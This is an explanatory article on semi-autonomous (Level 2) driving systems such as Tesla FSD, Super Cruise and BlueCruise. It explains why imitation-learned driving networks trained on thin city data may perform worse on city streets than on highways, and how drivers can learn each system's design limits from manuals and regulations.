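# Semi-autonomous cars on highways and city streets: where performance differs and how drivers can learn it

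## What a supervised driving system does and how it learns to drive

A supervised driving system steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible for what the car does. Tesla, General Motors, Ford and many Chinese carmakers sell such systems, and people often call cars with them semi-autonomous. Early versions kept a car in its lane on a highway and maintained its distance from the car ahead. Some newer ones also stop at traffic lights, turn at junctions and follow a route through a town. To decide when to switch a system on, a driver needs to know which roads it handles well, and a hundred highway miles without a mistake are weak evidence of how it will perform on a crowded street.

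### Who watches the road

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), from the British Department for Transport, explains the levels in plain language. Supervised driving systems are Level 2, and the simplest way to tell them from Levels 3 and 4 is by who must watch the road.

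At Level 2 the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver watches the road at all times and steps in when something is about to go wrong. At Level 3 the system also watches the road, under limited conditions. The driver may look away but has to take over on request. A United Nations regulation requires the system to allow at least ten seconds for this, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025). At Level 4 nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over, as long as the car stays inside its permitted environment. Waymo's driverless taxis in the United States and Apollo Go's in China work this way.

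These levels do not rank systems by skill. The only Level 3 car on sale in the United States in April 2025, a Mercedes-Benz, drove itself in heavy highway traffic at up to 40 mph in two states, according to Hua and colleagues. Tesla's Level 2 system makes turns at city intersections and drives through roundabouts. Tesla's *Article 39*, the filing with which the company sought European approval, cites two clauses of the J3016 standard under which a level expresses what the maker intends the feature for, and the order of the levels implies nothing about merit or sophistication. Tesla has an interest in this argument, since it wanted regulators to let a Level 2 system start manoeuvres by itself on city streets. The standard's wording does support the argument, but it also means that a Level 2 label is no evidence that a system is good.

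Tesla's latest software shows that equally skilled systems can have different levels of automation. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that customers would get the same software as the company's robotaxis. Customers still have to watch the road. Before any of their cars could run without a driver, they would have to come under Tesla's fleet management and its geofences, the digital boundaries that limit where a car may operate.

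A carmaker's offer to pay for crashes does not change the level either. *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Chinese company BYD became the first mainstream carmaker to offer a guarantee covering accidents during city navigation, for one year. The car remains at Level 2 because the driver still has to watch the road. Level 3 cars are rare. Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had each put one on the market by 2025, and China gave conditional approval to its first two, from Changan and BAIC, in December of that year, as the Singapore newspaper Zaobao reported in *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026).

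### Design domains and road classes

The operational design domain supplies some of the information that a system's level leaves out. It is the set of places, road types, weather, traffic, speeds and times of day in which the maker designed the system to work. Under J3016, a proper description of a system needs both its level and its domain. *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, starts from this point.

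They also distinguish between two kinds of limits on a domain. Some stay in one place, such as the end of the highway, tunnels and toll booths, so a driver can know them before setting out. Others change from second to second, such as the visibility of the lane markings or the behaviour of the car in front, and only sensors or an attentive driver can detect them. Ford's BlueCruise has both kinds. It works hands-free only on highways that Ford has approved in advance, which a driver can look up on a map at home. Ford also requires clearly visible lane markings, and a driver can't tell from a map whether rain will hide them.

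A domain describes where the maker intended the system to be used, but it does not measure how well the car drives there. A domain that covers nearly every road gives the driver almost no help in telling where the car drives well from where it drives poorly. Telling these places apart requires a way of sorting roads. Tesla's filing uses four classes, in line with definitions from the US Federal Highway Administration, and gives the miles that North American owners drove on each in 2025.

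| Road class | What happens there | Share of miles with Tesla's system on | Share of miles driven by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Fast traffic flowing one way, usually behind a median; ramps instead of junctions; no pedestrians or cyclists | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial | Through traffic at a fairly steady speed, with few driveways or stops | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | Slow traffic inside a town: junctions, signals, buses, parked cars, pedestrians, cyclists | 22% | 33% |
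| Local access | Residential and service streets, typically under 30 km/h, where cars arrive and leave | 4% | 11% |

The left-hand column of figures covers 1.9 billion miles in cars with Tesla's newer computer, and the right-hand column covers Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Owners use the system more on highways than in town, but the gap is narrowing. Highways made up 73% of the system's miles in early 2024 and 62% at the end of 2025, a shift Tesla attributes to a major software release at the end of 2024. These figures show where people drove with the system on, not what data it learned from, which makers seldom publish.

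### From recorded driving to a path on the road

Older lane-keeping systems hardly learn to drive. A camera finds the painted lines, software works out where the middle of the lane is, and a rule written by an engineer sets how much the wheel turns based on how far the car has drifted from the middle. The software that finds the lines may be a trained network, but people decided how the car should respond to them. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, a bulletin covering 2021 and 2022 models, describes a system of this kind, which uses satellite positioning and a stored map to locate the car and a camera that detects the marked lanes to help it steer.

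Engineers improve such a system by adding one behaviour at a time. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) reports that drivers kept taking the wheel next to large trucks to gain some room, so Ford made the car shift slightly away whenever it detects a truck in the next lane. This approach works well on highways, where the range of situations is fairly small. On a town street, the car would need one rule for a double-parked van, another for a cyclist coming round it, and a third for the two together.

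A driving network gets its behaviour from examples instead. The general method goes by the name of imitation learning, and in outline it runs like this:

1. Cars record short clips. Each clip holds what the cameras saw and what the human driver then did.
2. Engineers select the clips for training. They want good driving, and they look for rare events that a random sample would mostly miss.
3. The network receives the camera frames up to some moment and puts out a path, meaning the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds.
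4. A program measures the distance between that path and the one the human actually drove.
5. The program then changes the network's internal numbers, its parameters, by a small amount in the direction that shrinks the error, and goes on to further clips.

Write *p* for the network's path in a clip, *h* for the human's path, and *d*(*p*, *h*) for the distance between them. Over *N* clips, training in its simplest form tries to make this average small:

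*E* = (1/*N*) × [*d*(*p*₁, *h*₁) + *d*(*p*₂, *h*₂) + … + *d*(*pₙ*, *hₙ*)], where the last term belongs to clip *N*.

If a human moved 1.5 metres to the left to pass a parked van and the network's path moves only half a metre, the error at that point is one metre. The correction makes the network slightly more likely to leave a wider gap when similar frames come in, without anyone having written a rule about vans. Because *E* is an average, types of street that appear in few clips have little weight in it.

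Tesla confirms this outline for its own system but little else. Its filing describes a network that imitates good human driving, eight cameras, and a large collection of training clips that includes situations most drivers never meet. The filing doesn't break down the clips by type of road. With version 12 of its software, the company moved to "end-to-end" networks, in which training shapes the whole chain from camera frames to path. Some of the training data comes from outside Tesla's own cars. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), the company says it trained version 15's vision encoder, which turns raw images into a usable description of the scene, on millions of internet videos.

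The two designs also behave differently at their limits. When BlueCruise can no longer find the lane lines, it sounds a tone, displays "RESUME CONTROL" and returns control to the driver. The simple imitation network described above produces a path for any frames it receives, whether or not they resemble its training data. Engineers can add checks, but losing the lane lines is no longer an obvious point for the system to hand back control.

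### The main systems in late 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has the widest reach of the American systems. Owners can use it on any type of roadway, including residential and city streets, and can switch it on at any speed below 85 mph, according to Tesla's support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. It is on sale in about 20 markets. In Europe, Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving after German objections to the old name, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Version 15 began to reach a first group of American customers on 21 November 2026. Cars with the older computer run a cut-down version 14, and Tesla has not said whether they will get the new one. So two FSD owners may have quite different software, and what one has learned about its weaknesses may not apply to the other's car.

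GM's Super Cruise works only on roads that GM has mapped in advance with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. It began on divided highways and, according to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026), now also covers mapped secondary roads with clearly visible lane markings. The network has grown from a little over 200,000 miles in the earlier bulletin to more than 600,000 in an expansion that GM (2024) announced. GM does not claim that the car can navigate town-centre junctions by itself.

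Ford has limited its hands-free system, BlueCruise, to highways. It works at speeds under 80 mph on 130,000 miles of controlled-access road in the United States and Canada, about 97% of such road in the two countries. It can disengage in construction zones, on sharp curves, or where a lane is too narrow or too wide. GM and Ford both plan systems for 2028 that let the driver look away from the road, starting on highways.

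In China, assisted city driving is a mass-market feature. Carmakers sell "navigate on autopilot" (NOA), which follows a route and changes lanes by itself, and the more advanced versions also work on city streets. According to an official quoted by Gasgoo, about 15 million of the country's 61 million passenger cars with Level 2 functions had some form of NOA by August 2026. BYD fits its God's Eye system across most of its range, and the A and B versions include city navigation.

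China's mandatory standard for these systems takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to People's Daily's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), it covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems. Gasgoo reports that the standard requires navigation-assisted systems to disengage before intersections. If that applied to all of them, it would end city navigation as makers now sell it. But in the same article Gasgoo expects makers to keep competing over city driving, so the claim needs checking against the standard itself.

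### Reliance, calibration and mental models

A driver's reliance on the system consists of where they use it and how closely they watch it. Reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual performance in each setting. It depends on the driver's mental model, which is their set of beliefs about what the system can do, where it can do it, and why it fails.

A woman driving home from another city in a Tesla might keep FSD on for forty minutes of highway, checking her mirrors and correcting nothing. The car then takes the exit and drives into the town centre, where a bus is pulling out and a cyclist is coming up on the right. If the system is weaker here and her reliance is calibrated, she watches the car's planned path more closely and keeps her foot near the brake, or she switches the system off. If her mental model is only that the car has driven perfectly all evening,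 she changes nothing. Ford's BlueCruise would notify her at the end of the approved highway and hand back control, but FSD keeps driving into town, so any change in supervision has to come from her.

The junction near the station, where five roads meet, is hard for every driver, including her. The system may or may not handle it worse than she would, and drivers often don't know which is true. The Department for Transport's review of 59 studies found that people frequently overestimate what Level 2 systems can do in bad conditions and complex traffic.

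Drivers can also rely on a system too little, or change how much they rely on it for reasons unrelated to how well it drives. A Changan executive said 20.9% of cars had city NOA but put its use below 6.3%, and in a survey by the broker Soochow Securities, a fifth of owners said they were afraid to use it. This may be too much caution or good judgement, but it is impossible to tell without failure rates. Gasgoo reports that use of BYD's automated parking rose from 21% to 93% when the company promised to cover accidents during parking, even though the promise did not change the parking software.

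Drivers sometimes rely on a system inappropriately even when they understand it. In an early study, Seppelt and colleagues asked 13 Tesla owners in which conditions they frequently used Autopilot, the company's older system. Seven named rain or snow, which the owner's manual specifically listed as harmful to the system's performance. The sample is tiny, and only six of the 13 had learned about the system from the manual. The researchers could not say whether the seven were unaware of this limit or knew about it and used Autopilot anyway. Better information would help only the drivers who were unaware.

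## How thin training data on city streets leads to worse driving there

A driver can predict roughly where a system will drive poorly, even without a list of the clips it learned from. Researchers have worked out mathematically how thin training data affects a driving network and have measured the effect on networks whose training data they controlled.

### What an average error leaves out

To see how much each kind of road counts in *E*, the average error that training tries to shrink, group the clips by road class. With the four classes from Tesla's filing, the average becomes

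*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + *w*₃*e*₃ + *w*₄*e*₄,

where *w*₁ is the share of clips that come from highways, *e*₁ is the average error on those clips, and so on for the other classes. The shares add up to 1.

Take two invented networks and, for simplicity, only two kinds of road. Highways supply 90% of the clips and town streets 10%.

| | Error on highways | Error in town | Average at 90% highway | Average at 45% highway |
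|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.3 m | 1.5 m | 0.42 m | 0.96 m |
| Network B | 0.4 m | 0.7 m | 0.43 m | 0.57 m |

Training favours network A because its average error on the training data is a centimetre lower than network B's, even though its error in town is more than twice B's. B is much better for someone who drives 45% of their miles on highways, about the share for Teslas driven by hand.

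This trade-off arises when a network is too small, or trained too briefly, to do well on both kinds of road. A large network could reduce both errors as far as the data allow, however the two are weighted. The shortage of town clips is a separate problem that would remain.

In an Nvidia study, a driving network's average error gave little indication of how well it handled the difficult parts of driving. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained an imitation network on up to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. With all of that data, its planned position three seconds ahead was off by an average of 0.91 metres. The error was 0.88 metres when the car kept its lane, 1.54 metres when it changed lanes and 1.73 metres when it turned. The overall average is close to the lane-keeping figure because lane keeping made up 91.8%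 of the data and turns only 5.2%.

About 52% of this data was urban and 36% came from motorways, but even in town a car spends most of its time following a lane. So a network can be weak at junctions even if most of its training data did not come from highways, and the share of each manoeuvre in the data may be more informative than the share of each road class.

### Few examples, missing situations and hard tasks

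Nvidia's network could be worse at turns because it had few examples of them, because the test turns involved situations missing from its data, or because turning is harder to learn no matter how much data there is. The cause matters because a maker can fix a shortage of examples in the next software version but may not be able to do much about a task that is hard in itself.

A shortage of examples is the easiest of these to demonstrate. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), working with the carmaker Li Auto, sorted 4 million clips, over 30,000 hours of driving, into 23 types of scenario. They picked two types on which their network did badly. Judging by the labels, these were changing lanes towards a side road and joining a main road or highway from a side road. They then increased the share of these clips in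 a training set of 2 million, keeping the total the same.

For the rarer type, joining the main road, the number of training clips rose from 643 to 1,485 and then 2,569. As it did, the average distance between the planned path and the human's path fell from 0.786 to 0.653 and then 0.593, a drop of about 25%. For the other type, the number of clips rose from 4,972 to 21,836, and the average distance fell by 33%.

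These are large gains for so little data. Zheng and colleagues found that, across the whole dataset, error is proportional to the number of clips raised to the power −0.188. At that rate, four times as much data of every kind would cut the average error by about 23%. Performance at joining the main road improved by slightly more than that with fewer than 2,000 extra clips.

In the same study, networks sometimes did worse in situations that were missing from their training data altogether. The researchers removed two scenario types from training: moving aside for an obstacle on a highway, and waiting in a queue to turn. A network trained on 50,000 clips did clearly worse on these than on similar scenarios it had learned from. With 2 million clips, most of the gap was gone, and the network handled the highway obstacles better than some scenarios that were in its training data. The researchers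 attribute this to the network combining skills it had learned separately, such as driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed.

I don't think this result carries over to a network trained only on highway clips, because those clips would lack the parts as well, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing or a car turning left across oncoming traffic.

Some tasks stay hard however much data a network gets. At Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict how road users will move, drawing on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The prediction error *L* fell as they spent more computation *C* on training, and this curve fitted the results best:

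*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞, with *b* below zero.

The first term shrinks towards zero as *C* grows, while *L*∞ stays constant. *L*∞ may reflect the unpredictability of traffic, since a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and recorded data can't determine which. Baniodeh and colleagues also give other possible explanations, including the limited dataset and the reduced description of each scene that their networks received. They found the paths of other vehicles harder to predict than that of Waymo's own car. This is a disadvantage on city streets, where a car meets more road users whose movements it has to predict.

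Error can also level off because the network is too small. The turning error of Nvidia's smaller network began to flatten near 8,192 hours of driving, but a larger network matched that error with about 2,600 hours. For the smaller network, Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 1% improvement in overall error would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement about 273,000. When improvement takes that much more driving, it makes more sense for a carmaker to look for the right clips than to record more of everything.

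### From familiar roads to unfamiliar ones

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a network was trained on and those it meets in use. In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how much error such a shift can cause. Applied to a model trained on highways and used in town, it reads

*e*(town) ≤ *e*(highway) + ½*d* + *β*.

*Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), a paper on finding opinions in text, gives the inequality in this form. The theorem covers models that sort cases into classes, and *e* is the share of cases a model gets wrong. A driving network outputs a path instead, so the inequality can guide reasoning here but doesn't give a figure for a real car.

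The term *β* is the combined error, highway plus town, of the best single model available. Call that model *h*\*, and call the trained model *h*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, outlines the proof:

1. In town, *h* is wrong at most as often as *h*\* is wrong plus as often as the two disagree.
2. Their disagreement in town is at most their disagreement on highways plus ½*d*. That is what *d* measures: how far the disagreement between two models can change from one setting to the other.
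3. On highways, they disagree at most as often as *h* is wrong plus as often as *h*\* is wrong.
4. Adding these up gives the inequality.

If *h* is wrong in 1% of highway cases, *β* is 2% and ½*d* is 20%, its error in town could be as high as 23%. It could also be 1%, because the inequality sets only an upper limit. When *d* is large, that limit is too high to show that the error in town is low.

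A driver learns only about *e*(highway) from a hundred good highway miles. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that no single model could do well in both settings if *β* were large. For driving, *β* is probably small, given a big enough network, because ordinary people manage both kinds of road. The remaining term, *d*, is large when a program can easily tell data from the two settings apart, as it can with highways and city streets.

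Highway data alone can't guarantee good driving in town, no matter how engineers use it. If two cities had identical highways but only one allowed right turns on red, highway clips from the two would look the same. A network trained only on those clips would behave the same way in both cities, so it would either break the rule in the city that forbids the turn or hold up traffic in the one that allows it.

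Experiments show how large the loss can be. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) put several public driving datasets into one format and trained models to predict where other vehicles would be six seconds later. One test used 30,000 examples from each of three datasets, so dataset size could not explain the differences in scores. Each score below is roughly the error, in metres, of the best of the model's six guesses, plus a small penalty if the model gave that guess a low probability.

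| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| Waymo's data | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| All three | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.13 |

Each model did best on the dataset it was trained on. The model trained on Waymo's data did best on the other datasets, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the variety of Waymo's data, which has about twice the proportion of turns. More data did not make up for a mismatch between the training and test datasets. With the full datasets, a larger model trained on 1.8 million Waymo examples scored 3.10 on nuScenes (lower is better), slightly worse than the 2.86 it scored when trained on 32,000 nuScenes examples.

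Combining all the data lowered that score to 2.27, with most of the improvement in the rarer manoeuvres. The score for left turns improved from 4.85 to 2.82, while the score for straight driving improved from 2.58 to 2.31. The more varied data barely helped in the hardest cases, where vehicles departed furthest from a simple continuation of their earlier movement, and the score only fell from 4.25 to 4.20.

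Networks that plan the car's own path also lose accuracy in unfamiliar cities. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only on data from Boston had an average error of 0.61 metres there and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. This is a severe test because traffic in Singapore, unlike in Boston, drives on the left.

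*Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) removed every Pittsburgh scene, about 9% of the training data, and retrained three planners. On a standard planning score, the two planners that use sensors lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. Pittsburgh supplied only 22 of the 136 test drives, so an 11-point loss there lowers the overall average by only about 1.8 points. The third planner uses no sensors and still lost 3.3 points, which suggests that part of the gap comes from how people drive in Pittsburgh rather than how the streets look.

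### How small mistakes grow

Most of these tests are open-loop, meaning the network plans a path for recorded footage and a program compares that path with what really happened. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and its steering determines what it faces next, so a small mistake can lead to a larger one.

Ross and Bagnell worked out how fast such mistakes can add up. Suppose a network makes *H* decisions in a row and, in situations a human driver would get into, differs from the human with probability *ε* each time. One early mistake may put the car in a position that no training clip contains, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong too. There are *H* chances to make a mistake and each can spoil up to *H* decisions, so the expected number of wrong decisions can grow as *εH*², up to a maximum of *H*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*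 (2020) attributes this growth to an inability to get back on track.

If a car makes ten decisions a second and *ε* is one in 100,000, the worst case is 0.1 bad decisions over ten seconds and 3.6 over a minute. A drive six times as long therefore has 36 times as many bad decisions in the worst case.

The classic remedy is DAgger, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced and tested on steering in a racing game. The network drives, an expert records what they would have done at each point it reached, and those answers go into the next round of training. The data then includes recoveries from the network's mistakes, which recordings of good human driving rarely contain.

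In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, the worst-case cost grows in proportion to *H* rather than quadratically. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, and the network must be able to represent what the expert does. The network must also use the same parameters at every step, whereas the older proofs allowed a separate rule for each step. Training must use the logarithmic loss, a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the expert's action.

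Human drivers don't meet the first condition, since two good drivers will pass the same van differently. Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth remains in general for experts who vary, though it can disappear when single mistakes are easy to recover from. It is easier to recover from drifting slightly to the left in an empty highway lane than from pulling out in front of a bus, so this exception probably fits highways better than town centres. Their theorems also assume that the network drives in the same environment as the expert did, so they offer no guarantee for a network that moves from highways into town.

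Closed-loop experiments have given different results on how much adding data helps. Nvidia's networks stopped improving after 256 hours of training data and left the drivable area about once per kilometre, although their open-loop error kept falling. That test used only two simulated highway scenes. In Li Auto's simulator, scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first and then more slowly. At Waymo, failures kept falling as training grew. Waymo's networks received a processed description of the road and its users instead of camera images, so differences between real and simulated images did not affect them. This may explain some of the difference in results.

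Unfamiliar situations also lower closed-loop scores. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven learned driving models in the CARLA simulator on familiar routes and on routes that departed from their training. On the unfamiliar routes, their combined score for driving quality and completed routes fell by 16.3% on average. PlanT 2.0 had one of the largest drops, at 25%. It receives the true positions of objects from the simulator and doesn't need to recognise anything, so its trouble must lie in deciding what to do.

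None of these experiments trains a network on highways and tests it in town. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such test, though it did not cover older work on lane detection or highway traffic. The closest experiments divide the data by place. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), for example, trains in two simulated towns and tests in two others. A carmaker could easily run the missing experiment by keeping the number of clips fixed, varying the share from highways, and reporting the error for each road type. Until someone publishes such a test, any estimate of the highway-to-town gap is a guess based on gaps between cities and datasets.

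### What Tesla's mileage says about coverage

The closest public proxy for the mix of highway and city driving in Tesla's training data is where its customers drive. The highway share of miles driven with FSD fell from 73% in early 2024 to 62% in late 2025, moving closer to the share for Teslas driven by hand, which stayed at about 45%.

Total mileage grew much faster than the split between road types changed. Tesla recorded 5.7 million FSD miles on urban collectors in the first quarter of 2024 and 155 million in the third quarter of 2025. Mileage on local access roads rose from 0.9 million to 30 million over the same period. If the training data reflected this use, it would still contain more highway than town driving, but town driving would no longer be scarce in absolute terms.

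The mix of roads in the training data probably doesn't closely match where drivers use the system. An imitation network learns from human driving, but during FSD miles the software is driving. Waymo's researchers excluded all automated miles from their study. Engineers also select which clips to use, and may include one near miss at a junction but nothing from a million uneventful miles. They can also add simulated scenes or give some clips more weight.

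Miles also understate how much city driving is available for training, because clips are measured in seconds and a mile in town takes longer. If average speeds are 60 mph on highways, 40 on arterials, 20 on urban collectors and 15 on local roads, highways account for 62% of FSD miles but about 37% of the driving time. For Teslas driven by hand, the highway share of time is about 22%, so if Tesla picked clips at random from its customers' own driving, most would come from outside highways. Waymo's dataset averages 12.5 mph, so much of it must be slow driving or standing still.

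The description "trained mostly on highway data" is poorly supported for a current city-driving system unless its maker confirms it. It may fit an older lane-keeping product much better. In either case, the description doesn't establish how well the car drives in the city. Collision rates by road type are more direct evidence of that.

### How makers can make up for thin data

Selecting clips is the best-supported way to stop the car's performance on a type of road from depending on that road's share of the raw data. If town streets supply 10% of the clips, using each of them nine times gives town and highway equal weight in *E*. Repeating clips helps with the weighting but doesn't add situations missing from the data. In its experiment, Li Auto also found additional clips, and a few thousand were enough to make a clear difference.

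Training can also continue without examples of human driving in the new city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) starts with a network trained in Singapore and adapts it to Boston and Pittsburgh using a reward function, a formula that scores how well the car drives. The adapted versions clearly outperformed the original in both cities. *CityGen* (2026) uses detailed maps to generate artificial street scenes in the style of a target city, and reports better scene recognition and path planning there.

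Other remedies have recovered only part of the loss. Adjusting the Boston-trained planner while it drove in Singapore closed between 10% and 36% of the gap, depending on the district. Broad pretraining, such as Tesla's use of internet video, could supply images of streets that a maker's own cars seldom visit. But in *Fail2Drive*, the performance of SimLingo, a driving system built on a pretrained vision-language model, still fell 23% on unfamiliar routes, a larger drop than two of the three other strong systems had.

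Training data coverage is most useful for predicting how well the car will handle particular situations. An unprotected left turn across a busy road is rare in the data and depends on other people's decisions, and a mistake there is hard to undo. A quiet residential street may account for a tiny share of the miles and still be easy, because the car can slow down and most of what happens there also happens elsewhere. A driver who watches more closely before the left turn than on the quiet street is predicting the car's performance better than one who only distinguishes highways from town roads.

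## Finding out which roads a system was built for

A driver can learn a good deal from a carmaker's documents about where a system is meant to be used, but much less about where it drives well. Sometimes the car also lets the driver use the system on roads that the manual excludes.

### Four sets of roads

Most of the confusion comes from treating four sets of roads as one:

- *T*, the roads that the training data cover well
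- *D*, the roads for which the maker designed the system
- *P*, the roads on which the car permits the driver to switch it on
- *U*, the roads on which drivers use it

*U* lies inside *P*, since drivers can use the system only where it can be switched on. No other relation among the four is guaranteed. If *P* includes roads outside *D*, a driver can use the system on roads its maker never intended. If *D* includes roads outside *T*, the maker has approved the system for roads it had little chance to learn from. *D* can also change with the weather and traffic.

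The sets look very different for a system confined to mapped highways and one that works almost anywhere.

| | Ford's BlueCruise, hands-free | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| *T*: well covered in training | Unclear | No breakdown by type of road |
| *D*: designed for | Controlled-access highways with clear lane markings | Any type of roadway |
| *P*: permitted by the car | Only highways that Ford has approved | Almost any road |
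| *U*: used by drivers | Some part of the approved highways | Mostly highways, but more than a third of miles on other roads |

With BlueCruise, the approved roads all lie within the design domain, at least as far as fixed limits go. It would hardly matter if Ford's training data contained no town streets, because the car won't drive hands-free on them. With FSD, *D* and *P* are nearly the same and so large that comparing them doesn't show where the system is weak. The important comparison is between *D* and *T*, but *T* isn't public.

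A maker's choice of *P* can also change *T* later. Tesla (2025) argued, in a motion to overturn a jury verdict, that restricting its older system, Autopilot, to certain roads would have limited its data gathering to "a handful of already-approved roads". Allowing a system on more roads may therefore help improve it there, but until it improves, drivers on those roads have to catch its mistakes.

Many drivers restrict *U* by themselves. In March 2021, Klingegård and Larsson surveyed drivers about two simpler features, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, for *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*. Of the 1,002 users of adaptive cruise control, 97% felt comfortable using it on highways, 37% on city streets, and 23% on roads with traffic lights or roundabouts. Of the 461 users of lane keeping, 88% felt comfortable using it on highways, 25% on city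 streets, and 14% on roads with traffic lights or roundabouts. The respondents had answered a Facebook advertisement and about 85% were men, so they don't represent Swedish drivers in general. Drivers may also use a feature where they don't feel comfortable with it, or not use it where they do.

### What each kind of document tells the driver

The driver needs to know exactly which system the car has before reading about it. Tesla warns on its support page that features vary with the hardware, software version, region, model and year, so the owner's manual on the car's touchscreen is a safer starting point than a general web page.

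In a manual, phrases such as "designed for", "intended for" and "not for use" describe the design domain. *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a 2020 report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists the conditions in an older Tesla Autopilot manual. Tesla had designed the system for limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic. It was "not for use on city streets where traffic conditions are constantly changing", nor on winding roads with sharp curves or in bad weather with poor visibility.

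Tesla no longer excludes city streets for FSD. With FSD on, the car "attempts" to reach the destination, including by "stopping at and negotiating intersections". The support page doesn't list any weather conditions in which owners should avoid the system, and refers them to the manual for further instructions. FSD is a different and far more capable product than the Autopilot of 2019, so the broader wording partly reflects better software.

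Marketing and instructions can appear on the same page. At the top of its page, Tesla claims that FSD can drive the car "almost anywhere" under supervision, but further down it uses the more cautious word "attempts". The cautious wording is more useful to a driver looking for limits, since a maker has little reason to understate its product's abilities in an advertisement.

A map of permitted roads, such as those for BlueCruise and GM's Super Cruise, is the most precise of these documents. It shows the fixed limits of *P* road by road, and a fleet manager can check a week's delivery routes against it. However, a road may be missing because the maker hasn't surveyed it yet, rather than because it is difficult.

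Messages in the car are useful for limits that change during a drive, but only if the car can detect those limits. Many messages concern the driver's hands and eyes, and a driver who obeys all of them may still be on a road the system wasn't designed for.

Drawing on earlier research, Klingegård and Larsson report that car makers typically tell drivers about unclear lane markings, blocked sensors and extreme temperatures, but rarely about bad weather or bright light. In their own survey, 48% of lane keeping users had been forced to turn the feature off because of weather and 45% because of glare, by far the most common reasons on the list.

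Regulatory and court filings contain details that owners seldom see. Tesla's European filing gives miles driven by road class, and in its court motion the company explained that Autopilot relied on cameras and clear lane markings rather than maps. Companies write such documents to win approvals or lawsuits, so their factual statements about the design are more useful than their conclusions about safety.

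None of the Tesla documents described here gives the make-up of the company's training data. Other carmakers may disclose this for systems on sale, but no such disclosure has been found. The nearest equivalents are research papers. For example, Nvidia's researchers published the urban and motorway shares of the training data for their experimental network. Those figures apply only to that network, so a driver can't assume that a production car was trained on a similar mix.

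### What makers should tell drivers, and what they must

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out what makers of supervised driving systems must disclose. Europe and many other places have adopted these rules, but the United States has not. The regulation defines "system boundaries" as the limits within which the maker designed a system to help the driver, together with the conditions that affect its ability to work as intended.

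Besides the user manual, the maker must provide free information in language that a non-technical reader can understand. It has to cover:

- what the system can and cannot do, and the driver's responsibilities
- the system boundaries
- what the car does when it reaches or exceeds a boundary
- how the system switches on and off, and how the driver can override it
- what the messages and signals mean

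The maker must not describe the system in a way that would mislead customers about its capabilities, limits or level of automation. The list doesn't require the maker to disclose the system's training data or its failure rates on different roads.

The car must also tell the driver in good time when it detects that it is approaching a boundary. If it detects that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. But the regulation requires only that a system "shall aim to" detect its boundaries. UNECE explains elsewhere in the text that this phrase marks requirements a system may not always be able to meet.

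The car can't detect some boundaries. For each of these, the maker has to satisfy the approval authority that the system remains safe anyway, but the maker doesn't have to tell drivers which boundaries the car can detect. This would be one of the most useful facts in the file for someone deciding how closely to watch the road, because a driver can't expect a warning at a boundary the car can't detect.

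The regulation's introduction also states that neither the rules nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material. The rules may change. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists an April 2026 proposal to amend the paragraphs on system boundaries.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, advise makers on how to communicate a system's design domain, its limitations and the driver's responsibilities (Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino, 2021, *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*). They also say that a system must restrict its own use to that domain, and that it should be intuitive enough to use properly with or without training.

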